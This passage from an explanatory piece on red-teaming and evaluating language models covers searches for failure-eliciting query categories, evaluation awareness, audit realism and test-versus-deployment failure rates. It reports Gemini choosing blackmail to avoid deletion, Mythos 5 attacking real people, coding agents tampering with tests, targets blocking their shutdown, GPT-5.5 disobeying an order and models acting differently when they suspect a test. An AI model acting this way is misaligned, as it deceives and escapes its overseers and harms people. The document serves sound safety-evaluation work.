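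A reward model scores how badly a reply violates a given principle. For each principle, Rahn and colleagues had Claude write replies of varying quality and had GPT-4.1-Mini pick the worse reply from a pair. The reward model learned scores that predict these choices. A gap of three points means GPT-4.1-Mini would pick the higher-scoring reply as worse about 95% of the time. The points have no other meaning, and each principle has its own scale.

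The fourth model is a filter. It gives a low score f(x) to a query x that openly asks for bad behaviour. If f(x) falls below a threshold τ, the program ignores the reward model and gives the reply y the lowest possible score:

r_filtered(x, y) = r(x, y) if f(x) ≥ τ, and r_min otherwise.

A high τ restricts the search to innocent questions, and a low one lets in malicious requests too. To score a category c, the program draws k = 16 queries from it, gets one reply to each, and takes the average:

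R_mean(c) = (1/k) × Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ).

### Two ways to search

Category-level reinforcement learning, or CRL, changes the category generator itself:

1. The category generator writes eight pairs of categories.
2. The query generator writes queries for each category, the target answers them, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. Within each pair, training makes the higher-scoring category more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores.
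4. The updated generator writes the next eight pairs.

The query generator stays fixed, so CRL cannot raise a query's score by filling it with strange wording that no category describes. During training, CRL uses the highest score in each category instead of the average. Rahn and colleagues found that using the highest score leads to categories with higher average scores.

Query-category iteration, or QCI, trains nothing. It keeps a pool of the five queries that have drawn the worst replies so far:

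1. Fill the pool. The program writes one query from each of 240 random categories and keeps the five with the highest scores.
2. Build a category. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the five queries with their replies and lists five attributes that they share.
3. Try subsets. The program writes 40 queries from subsets of each size, from a single attribute to all five, and another 40 from random categories.
4. Update the pool with any new queries that score higher, and return to step 2.

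The third step helps remove attributes that do not matter. Suppose the first category describes formal messages from executors, but the formality is a coincidence. Some subsets will leave it out, and if the informal messages do just as badly, they enter the pool and Claude has less reason to list formality next time. The random categories may lead the search to something else. In practice QCI quickly settles near its starting point, so Rahn and colleagues run 15 searches in parallel and take the best category found.

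### What the searches found

Rahn and colleagues took 12 principles from Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They tried the method on seven models and measured search efficiency on four. Each algorithm, as well as a baseline that sampled random categories, could send the target 102,400 queries, enough for 6,400 categories of 16 queries each. The table gives the best category's score for GPT-4.1-Mini, averaged over three runs.

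| Principle the target should follow | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not threaten humanity or advocate AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Do not abuse the user | −1.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Do not discriminate by religion | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Do not support illegal behaviour | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling for every model and principle tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested on all 12 principles, CRL found a higher-scoring category than QCI for 11 of them. QCI improves faster at first, which makes it the better choice for a small budget.

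These comparisons did not use the filter, so they include categories in which the user invites a bad reply. CRL's best category for eliciting abuse from GPT-4.1-Mini had more than ten attributes, including an instruction to be rude and a string of Spanish profanity. QCI's best category asked for insults in the style of the message board 4chan. Abuse that a user requests is a different problem from abuse in reply to an ordinary question, so the scores show how well the algorithms find bad replies but are weak evidence of how well they find bad replies to innocent questions.

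With the filter on, Rahn and colleagues describe individual categories instead of comparing scores. One of them, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has four attributes:

- The query is in Russian.
- It asks for negative aspects of Paris.
- It asks for honest information based on the complaints of tourists.
- It specifies how many points to list.

A separate judge classified 29.2% of replies in this category as presenting migrants as a problem. Rahn and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time, trying five alternatives for each. For example, they replaced Russian with Ukrainian or Polish, Paris with Rome or Tokyo, tourists with local residents, and the number of points with a word count. All 20 changes lowered the rate, so the language and the format of the list matter as well as the topic. They also report that questions about the future of technology are far more likely to produce talk of AI supremacy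 when they are in Chinese and ask for a sequential list.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such combinations in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers train a model on many separate datasets, and the model can learn accidental features of each one. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the public training data for the model Tülu 3, with 85% of those uses in a single dataset of coding problems. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code, even when nobody asked for any.

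To find these failures, Murray and colleagues use a simpler search called SURF. It keeps a weight for every attribute instead of a single best category. The weight is the sum of the scores of all the queries in the pool that have the attribute:

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, summed over pooled queries j with attribute a.

In each round, the program picks up to five attributes for each of about 360 new queries, favouring attributes with high weights. All 75 queries left at the end of one search drew an unjustified refusal from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the same search found only one such query for Opus 4.5. These queries were selected by a search, so the numbers are not failure rates in any natural category. When Murray and colleagues reworded the worst queries in 20 ways while keeping the substance, the failure rates fell only slightly. In the Paris category, changing the substance lowered the failure rates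 every time. Attributes therefore seem to describe these failures better than exact wording does.

### The category with the highest rate

Suppose the bank has now added unsuitable investment advice to its threat model, and the assistant gives such advice in 0.03% of all conversations. A search finds three categories, each inside the one before:

| Category | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 conversations |
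|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks what to do with savings | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| The savings come from an inheritance | 0.05% | 30% | 1.5 |
| The customer also writes formally and asks for exactly five options | 0.0005% | 90% | 0.045 |

The second category is a twentieth of the size of the first but contains three quarters of its failures. The third has by far the highest failure rate but contains about 2% of the first category's failures. If the bank has 10,000 conversations a day, the first category produces two failures a day and the third produces one every three weeks, so fixing only the third would hardly change what customers experience.

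Neither of Rahn and colleagues' algorithms takes a category's share of traffic into account. CRL maximises

J(θ) = E[R(c)], where the category generator with parameters θ writes c.

The generator at first writes categories that resemble those in real data, but each update moves it towards whatever scores well. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, but Rahn and colleagues left it out because it made training unstable. The fixed query generator helps keep queries typical of their category, even when the category is rare. QCI takes a sixth of each round's queries from random categories, but ranks everything in its pool by score alone.

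A search like this has a reason to keep narrowing, because whenever the parts of a group fail at different rates, at least one part fails more often than the whole. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* that, unless a group is uniform, some part of it differs more from the average than the whole does. CRL keeps adding attributes as the score rises, sometimes reaching ten or more. QCI stops at five because it instructs Claude to use five.

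CRL uses the highest score in a category, which may slightly weaken this pull toward narrower categories. If replies were either good or bad, a batch of 16 queries would produce at least one failure 28% of the time in the savings category, 99.7% of the time in the inheritance category and practically always in the narrowest one, so the last two would almost always get the same score. The real scores are graded, however, so a narrower category can still score higher if its worst reply is worse.

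The narrow category is still useful for some purposes. Rahn and colleagues, for example, want to find failures that will appear somewhere in a large deployment. In a service with a million conversations a day, the bank's narrowest category would produce four or five failures daily, and a single case of severe harm could justify a repair. However, the search does not establish how large the category is, so testers cannot tell from the score whether to expect five failures a day or one a decade.

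### Scores that count share

Statisticians have long searched datasets for unusual subgroups, and many of their scores do include size. A popular one is weighted relative accuracy, which *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) defines as the subgroup's share multiplied by its excess over the average rate. In the notation used for the bank, with V_all for the overall failure rate, it is μ(S) × (V(S) − V_all). *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives a general form with an exponent α that sets how much size counts:

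score(S) = μ(S)^α × (V(S) − V_all).

With α = 0, category size has no effect and the bank's narrowest category ranks first. With α = 1, which gives weighted relative accuracy, the broadest ranks first. The inheritance category ranks first for any α between about 0.24 and 0.91. The right value depends on whether the bank wants to explain a fault or reduce the number of affected customers.

Yang and colleagues therefore prefer to set a minimum share and look for the most extreme category above it. A minimum of 0.01%, or one conversation a day at the bank, would exclude the narrowest category and keep the inheritance one. A minimum share is also easier to explain to a manager than an exponent is.

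In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues instead train an attacking model to write prompts that both succeed and have low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text high probability. Such prompts are more likely to come up in harmless use. But low perplexity makes the prompts more realistic without making them more representative.

Every score that uses a category's share requires someone to measure that share. In a sample the size of Rahn and colleagues' dataset, the bank would expect 14,000 queries in its broadest category, 700 in the middle one and 7 in the narrowest. The shares of the first two categories are easy to estimate. Estimating the third would take a very careful search through more than a million messages and still give only a rough figure.

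### When to split, merge or drop an attribute

Counting failures alone has the opposite fault to maximising the failure rate, because it favours wide categories. A category always contains at least as many failures as any category inside it, so no category could score higher than "all queries", which doesn't help explain the failures. *HiBug2* (2025), which looks for weak spots in image models, notes that when a group is split, each part has no more examples than the whole, but the model's performance on it can be better or worse. Testers therefore need to track both the number of failures and the failure rate. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes an earlier tool for finding weak spots, which required a problematic group to be easy to understand, large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance.

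A category is worth splitting when its parts have clearly different failure rates and the worse part is large enough to act on. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure that arranges test questions in a tree, from broad skills to specific ones, and starts at the top. It reports a group if the model does significantly worse than a chosen threshold both on the group and on every sufficiently large subgroup directly below it. Otherwise it checks the subgroups in the same way, stopping when they become too small.

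The bank could use the same rule with a threshold of 5% failures:

- The savings category fails 2% of the time, so the program moves down.
- The inheritance category fails 30% of the time. Below it are the formal requests for five options, which are too rare to count, and everyone else with an inheritance.
- Everyone else fails 29% of the time, so the program stops and reports the inheritance category.

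The model fails on only about 0.5% of savings questions that don't involve inheritances, which confirms that the first split was useful. The second split would isolate just 3% of the inheritance failures. Unlike a split in CEGAR, which removes a false alarm, a split here describes a real failure more accurately.

Merging makes sense when two categories fail at similar rates and appear to have the same cause. Suppose customers with redundancy payments make up 0.01% of traffic and get unsuitable advice 28% of the time. Together with customers with inheritances, they account for 1.78 of the 2 failures per 10,000 among savings questions. Naming the merged category "customers who have received a lump sum" would also include lottery winners and people who have sold a house, whom nobody has tested. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model which does badly on an automatically discovered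 group often does not do badly on the complete group that the name suggests. The testers should try the new cases before using that name and, if the assistant handles them well, keep the description as "an inheritance or a redundancy payment".

Rahn and colleagues' format requires a query to have every attribute on the list, so it cannot express "or". Yang and colleagues show that if the data divide into uniform pieces and a group must contain a minimum share of the data, the best group consists of whole pieces plus at most part of one more. These pieces need not be adjacent, so a single list of attributes can miss the best group.

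An attribute can be removed from a category if doing so barely changes the failure rate, because the category then covers more people without becoming less accurate. Rahn and colleagues tried this on a category in which Claude Sonnet 4 writes about its own childhood and family in China. They repeatedly removed whichever attribute affected the failure rate least. They first removed the concise style of the request, then the required length, the Chinese language and the casual tone, which left only the topic, the Spring Festival. The failure rate fell along the way, so the shortest description was not the best one. The judge's verdicts also need checking in this example, because someone who asks for a casual essay about a family holiday may well want a first-person narrator, in which case the childhood memories are fiction written at the user's request.

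Sixteen queries are too few for most of these decisions. At a true rate of 30%, chance typically moves the result by about 11 percentage points. The bank would need nearly 300 queries on each side of the comparison to reliably tell 30% from 20%. These should be new queries, because the search selected the category for doing badly on the old ones. Weighting by share does not solve this. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues with 30 examples from the smaller group, a share-weighted score ranked a larger, ordinary group above a genuinely unusual one more than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues note that their procedure does not correct for testing many groups, so some may look weak by chance.

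### What the generators can miss

Both generators learned from the opening messages of public chats, without system prompts, tools or later turns. They could write the executor's first question to the bank, but not the fifth message, which gets him what he wants. SURF has the same limitation because it tests only single questions.

The people in the data are also unusual and have little in common with people checking their bank balance. According to *RAW* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research demonstration between April and August 2023, where users chose models from a list and could adjust the models' settings. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat compared with a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

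Rahn and colleagues' data cleaning changes the frequencies further. They removed repetitive traffic by hand and kept only one copy of identical messages, so a question that a thousand people typed word for word counts once. This suits a search for variety, but short, common questions lose most of their weight. The cleaning also affects the random-sampling baseline, which they liken to simulating a deployment. For that baseline, they sample categories from the altered mix and report the worst one, whereas simulating a deployment would mean sampling conversations and counting how many went wrong.

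Generators may also write too few rare queries. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that language models underestimate the probability of the sequences they are trained to model, especially rare ones, and overestimate the probability of rare ill-formed sequences. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 more recent models with people on questions that have many possible one-word answers, and found that the models' most common answer was about twice as dominant as people's. Generators trained directly on user messages may do better than these finished chat models, but a generator with the same tendency would write too many typical inheritance questions and too few unusual ones.

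The query generator was trained on lists of one to four attributes, but QCI gives it five and CRL sometimes gives it more than ten. The training data has no examples of natural queries with ten specified attributes, and Rahn and colleagues observed that queries became more alike as CRL's categories gained attributes.

Test queries can also miss a whole topic. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 synthetic questions for a university's question-answering system with 322 that students had asked. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the synthetic ones. Narrowing or widening the synthetic categories would not have uncovered a failure on calendar questions, because the search would have had none to start from.

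The bank could retrain both generators on its own logs to bring in its customers' topics and phrasing. It could also test the assistant on a sample of the logged messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests building test sets from earlier use or a small trial release, in the hope that future queries will resemble past ones. But the bank has no past queries for a new feature, such as letting customers upload a will.

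## Making scenarios more realistic

After several rounds of refinement, the bank's most successful scenario might include an executor due in court in ten minutes, every branch closed, the only manager who could help on a flight, and a line in the assistant's instructions saying that nobody reviews its conversations. The search kept each detail because it made a disclosure more likely, and did not penalise the improbable combination. The result may look staged to the assistant as well as to a person.

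Testers cannot simply remove a scenario's dramatic elements to make it more realistic. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, researchers who test Gemini models report that it is very hard to get a model to do anything concerning without some unnatural element in the scenario.

### What changes when the target suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model responds only to its context, so if a test gave it exactly the same instructions, messages and tool results as a real conversation, each reply would have the same probability in both. A model can recognize a test by its tells, which are features common in tests and rare in real use, such as suspiciously tidy customer records. If a bank's assistant reacts to these tells, the bank's tests measure its failure rate in conversations that customers never have.

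Google DeepMind found that Gemini's behavior varied with the kind of test it described in its reasoning. Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it described a trap or a safety evaluation, which fits the usual worry that a suspicious target behaves better than it otherwise would. It took more when it described a puzzle or a simulation. In one scenario, a company is about to delete an AI that has discovered an executive's affair, and Gemini reasoned that this was a classic puzzle and that blackmail was the solution. The finding is a correlation, but it means that the failure rate in contrived scenarios may be higher or lower than the rate in deployment.

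Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar split in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of its boundaries. To test whether these remarks caused the difference, they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had not mentioned testing, and 10 of the 11 shifted compliance in the expected direction.

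The size of the effect varies between models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some researchers try to measure the effect by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening the awareness pattern in a Llama model lowered its self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while weakening the pattern barely changed the rate. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that this kind of evidence assumes steering changes behaviour by changing awareness. Steering might also affect behaviour directly.

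Models' awareness of being tested also complicates comparisons between them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to send malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

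They also distinguish this from simulation awareness, in which the target recognizes that its surroundings are fake, and which may make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss a failure because the target called the situation a simulation. They were investigating an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated.

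### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-driven from environment-driven awareness of being tested. Task-driven awareness comes from the request itself, such as a stranger asking for someone else's balance, which would be suspicious even from a real customer. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the auditor's simulation, such as a lookup tool that returns "John Doe, £1,000.00".

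To separate the two, they logged their own institute's use of Claude Code and had an improved version of Petri recreate the same ordinary tasks. When models had to pick out the test from a pair of transcripts, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell the tests from real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that awareness in open-weight models depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is.

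The bank's testers can therefore fix the scenario's surrounding details without changing the threat model, but if they make the task more ordinary, the scenario may no longer test for the same harm.

### Filtering the auditor's actions

With Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic mainly tried to make the target's surroundings more realistic. It added a realism classifier, a language model that reads each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The classifier has to leave in the odd features that a seed needs, such as contradictory goals, and Anthropic acknowledges that the line between these and unrealistic details is not always clear.

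Researchers also rewrote the existing seeds by hand. They added specific names and places so the auditor had less to invent, and deleted remarks about a lack of oversight. They made opportunities to misbehave subtler and moved them later in the conversation. They reworked the whole premise of a few seeds.

Anthropic tested the two changes separately and together on ten targets, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the new seeds cut the rate of stated awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned testing in 20% of transcripts would mention it in about 10.5% with both changes.

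Most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read those transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the opportunity to act, which now came later and amid routine material. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from tests that didn't measure the behavior they were designed to measure.

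### Measuring realism by comparison

Counting the target's remarks about being tested misses any awareness it does not mention. In Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic found internal activity that largely distinguished tests from real use, though awareness had only modest effects on behaviour. Asking a model whether a transcript is a test is also unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labels real coding sessions as tests.

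Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, ask for a comparison instead. Their measure, the realism win rate, works like this:

1. Pair a transcript from an audit with one from real use.
2. Tell a judge that one of the two is a test, and ask it to rank them by realism.
3. Repeat with the same audit and each of the other real transcripts.
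4. Report the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the audit as more realistic.

If the judge cannot tell the difference, it will rank the audit transcript as more realistic 50% of the time. The comparison also removes the effect of general suspicion, because even a judge that would call both transcripts fake has to rank one as more realistic.

Kissane and colleagues used the measure on audits for reward hacking, in which a coding agent tampers with a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. The auditor gave the target a bug and a test that no fix could satisfy, and told it not to change the tests. When the auditor could copy or adapt real programs, instructions and tools from a library instead of inventing them, the average win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

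The target, Sonnet 4.5, tampered with the tests at about the same rate as before. Its cheating may not depend on realism, in which case the cruder audits were already measuring it accurately. But the judge still ranked the real transcript higher in two thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. Greater realism may also have made the target less cautious while the real code made cheating less tempting, so that the two effects cancelled out. And with 50 audits in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. In a repeat with the older Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly, with wide error bars.

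The library did not help when the task itself was the problem. In another scenario, the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it, and the target has a chance to block the shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero even with real resources. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

A well-made scenario can still have a low win rate. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to rank WildChat conversations with harmful requests as the least realistic. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias, so the win rate depends on both the judge and the real transcripts chosen for comparison.

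### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

An audit of an ordinary chatbot has no code to borrow, so the user's messages seem the natural thing to improve. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make them more realistic. The researchers took many opening messages from WildChat, each paired with a matching description, and showed them to a language model without chat training. Petri's auditor could then describe a message and choose among several versions that this model wrote.

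In a test on 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would get. The win rate for whole transcripts did not improve.

The judge's reasoning helps explain the difference. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases without the tool and 7% with it, but it still cited the harmful subject matter and a story that unfolded too neatly. For example, it wrote that people in a mental health crisis rarely test a chatbot's reasoning so systematically. When the judge misclassified a real conversation as a test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely a neat story. The neatness therefore seems to be a real difference between tests and real use, and one that testers can fix.

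In the bank scenario, a customer who makes exactly one argument per message, each a little stronger than the last, would still seem artificial even if the messages were better phrased. Real customers forget what they asked, paste the wrong reference number and leave halfway through.

### Having the target criticise the test

Whole transcripts improve when the auditor revises every action with the conversation so far in view. *Critique refinement*, from *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, does this with the help of a second copy of the target:

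1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. The copy explains what makes each draft look like a test, and the auditor rewrites it.
3. The copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one. Each draft goes through two such rounds.
4. The four survivors compete in pairs, and the winner goes to the target.

The table gives the results for 149 of Petri's seeds. The last column shows the change in the judge's overall score for concerning behaviour.

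| Target | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The target model is also the judge for the win rate, so the method optimises for what that model rates as realistic. This fits the goal of reducing evaluation awareness, but it does not show that the messages resemble what people write.

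Critique refinement is expensive, and the same money could pay for longer audits. The researchers gave ordinary Petri 235 turns instead of 30 and let it try several approaches per seed. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same reduced set of comparisons. The most concerning attempt scored higher for concerning behaviour than critique refinement, but mostly because the auditor had departed from the seed. Among attempts that stayed close to the seed, the scores were almost equal, at 0.36 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

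For coding agents, the researchers also built DISH, which runs the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, so the target's instructions and tool definitions are genuine. The auditor still invents the user's messages and the tool results. On 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Gains for the other three targets were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with four rounds of critique raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%.

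Ordinary tasks are also still hard to simulate convincingly. In re-creations of 50 real Claude Code sessions, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues obtained their near-chance results with older models, so a simulation that works on one generation of models may not work on the next.

### How the auditor's materials change the result

Real code can also reduce the failures an auditor finds. *Audit tools of the trade*, published in October 2026, gave Petri's auditor a single open-source program to draw on. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the average reward hacking score (on a scale from 1 to 10) fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the target was also Grok 4.5, and from 3.9 to 1.8 when the target was DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores started near 1, so they had little room to fall.

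Transcripts of the target attempting a benchmark of impossible coding tasks had the opposite effect. When the researchers gave them to the auditor, reward hacking rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditor probably benefited mainly from a better idea of how to build an impossible task, rather than from learning the target's weaknesses.

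The researchers then reran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios with that group's library of real code. Scores fell clearly in three of the four pairings, while the transcripts no longer made a difference. When the researchers graded yes or no, as Kissane and colleagues had, instead of on the ten-point scale, neither effect was significant. Kissane and colleagues may therefore have found no clear change partly because their scale was coarser, although the two experiments also used different models.

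The fall has two plausible explanations. Real code may limit the auditor to situations that tempt the target less, or more realistic situations may make the target less willing to cheat. Realism ratings rose in both pairings with Grok as the auditor, which fits either explanation, but only the second would be reassuring about the target's behavior.

### When the rewrite removes the cause

A scenario from the critique refinement experiment shows how the first explanation can apply. GPT-5.5 monitors emissions at a power station and can send an alert to the regulator. In the ordinary version, it finds that the station has exceeded its emissions limits and under-reported the amounts. A director orders it to stand down, and it learns that a false report will go out within the hour. It disobeys the order and sends a second alert.

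In the more realistic version, the station has not exceeded any limits, the manager is reachable, and nobody orders GPT-5.5 to do anything. GPT-5.5 raises one authorised alert and refers the remaining question to management. This does not show that it would obey an order to stand down, since it never received one. In Sonnet 4.6's realistic version, the crisis did occur, and Sonnet alerted the regulator.

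More realistic scenarios can also expose failures. Another seed makes the target a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times when the instructions stated this openly and the user asked for MDMA. But when the instructions read like those of an ordinary shop and the customer worried about unreliable sellers, it searched the listings and returned a ranked table, and identified its mistake one message later.

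A general score for staying on topic may not show when a scenario has lost the pressure that causes concerning behaviour. On a random subset of 50 seeds, critique refinement lowered GPT-5.5's average score for following the seed from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers traced this to its critiques, which kept the seed's specific goal in view 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. But in the full set of audits, concerning behaviour fell just as much in the audits that the judge rated as close to their seeds, many of which kept the setting but lost the pressure.

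The bank can avoid this by checking whether the suspected cause is still present in each new conversation. Suppose 100 conversations all include a claim of legal authority, and 30 end in a disclosure. After a rewrite for realism, only 12 do. If only 40 of the new conversations still include the claim, and all 12 disclosures are among them, the failure rate for such claims is still 30% and the assistant's behaviour has not changed. If all 100 still include it, the rate has fallen to 12%, perhaps because the old version encouraged the assistant to play along.

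Testers need three figures for each version of a scenario: its realism win rate, the share of conversations in which the suspected cause appeared, and the failure rate in those conversations. The suspected cause should appear at a fixed point, preferably in the first message. If it appears only after the assistant has been cooperative, the conversations that contain it are not a fair sample.

Another check is to test the rewritten scenario on an older model that is known to fail. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If the older model also stops failing after the rewrite, the rewrite may have removed what caused the failure, though the older model may also have been reacting to the artificiality of the original scenario.

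### Realistic but rare

Suppose the bank searches three years of logs and finds a single conversation in which two divorced executors of the same will take turns typing in one chat window. A test based on it would be realistic, but at 10,000 conversations a day, the situation occurs about once in 11 million conversations. Even if the assistant disclosed the balance every time, the bank could expect only one such failure every three years. By contrast, relatives who ask informally about another account make up 2% of traffic and succeed 4% of the time, which amounts to eight failures a day.

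A judge comparing scenarios for realism might mark down the scenario with the quarrelling executors because it is odd, as Sonnet 4.5 did with real harmful chats. The judge would then be confusing rare scenarios with fake ones, and its score would not reliably measure either rarity or fakeness.

Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness does little harm if tests and deployment have the same mix of tasks, because the target would be about equally suspicious in both. The bank's refined set does not meet this condition, since 80% of its tests involve claims of legal authority, compared with 0.2% of real conversations. The 30% failure rate for such claims could still be accurate, because a real executor would raise the same suspicions. But the assistant's average behaviour across the set would reflect far more suspicion than in real conversations.

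## Why failure rates in refined tests differ from deployment rates

The failure rate in deployment is the sum of μ(S) × V(S), each category's share of traffic times its failure rate. A refined set replaces the traffic shares with the tester's own, t(S), so its failure rate differs from the deployment rate by

gap = Σ (t(S) − μ(S)) × V(S)

The gap between test and deployment failure rates is zero if each category makes up the same share of the tests as of deployment inputs, or if the model fails at the same rate in every category. A refinement loop increases the share of tests from categories where the model fails often, so the gap tends to grow with every round.

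A simplified example shows how large the difference can get. A bank's assistant handles two categories of conversation. Customers cite a court order in 0.1% of conversations, and the assistant discloses the wrong account in 40% of these. In all other conversations, it fails once in 10,000.

- In deployment, the rate is 0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000.
- In a refined set with 80% of its tests in A, the rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.32, or 32%.

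If the auditor put 10% of its tests in A in an early round, 40% in a middle round and 80% in the last, the failure rate would rise from 4% to 16% to 32% without any change in the assistant.

The difference matters when someone uses a test result to predict the number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability measured in testing by the expected number of queries. That works only if future queries come in the same mix as the tests. At 10,000 conversations a day, the failure rate from the bank's refined tests would predict 3,200 failures a day, but the true figure is five.

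The failure rate in a refined test set can fall while the deployment rate rises. Suppose an update cuts A's failure rate from 40% to 20% but raises the rate outside A from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The rate in the refined set falls from 32% to 16%, while the deployment rate rises from 0.05% to 0.12%.

### Hard prompts and real traffic at OpenAI

Outsiders rarely see a model's failure rates both on hard prompts and in deployment, but Williams and colleagues published both for GPT-5.4. The hard prompts are OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. The table shows five of the nine categories.

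| Type of failure | Production, per 100,000 replies | Hard prompts | Hard-prompt rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 61 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 331 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0% | – |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0% | – |

No single factor converts hard-prompt failure rates into production rates. Violence is more than twice as common as sexual content on the hard prompts, but about an eighth as common in production. The two hard-prompt rates of zero are also misleading, since the model produced both kinds of content for real users. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content in production rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, while its hard-prompt rate stayed at zero.

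OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models, warns that its results are "not prevalence weighted". It uses two hard test sets, and their scores for emotional reliance (the risk that users come to depend on the model) moved in opposite directions. On real prompts, the safety score fell from 0.88 for the previous voice model to 0.82 for GPT-Live-1, though the drop was not statistically significant. On synthetic prompts, it rose from 0.72 to 0.91.

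OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases that the previous voice models had handled badly. This favours the new model, because the set leaves out prompts that only the new model gets wrong. AgentRedBench has a similar bias against Claude Haiku 4.5, because it kept only attacks that worked on that model.

### Weighting the tests

Statisticians can correct a skewed sample if they know how it is skewed. They give each test an importance weight, which is its category's share of traffic divided by its share of the tests:

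w(S) = μ(S) / t(S)

For the simplified bank, a test in A gets a weight of 0.001/0.8 = 0.00125, and any other test gets 0.999/0.2 = 4.995. In the weighted average, the tester's shares cancel out:

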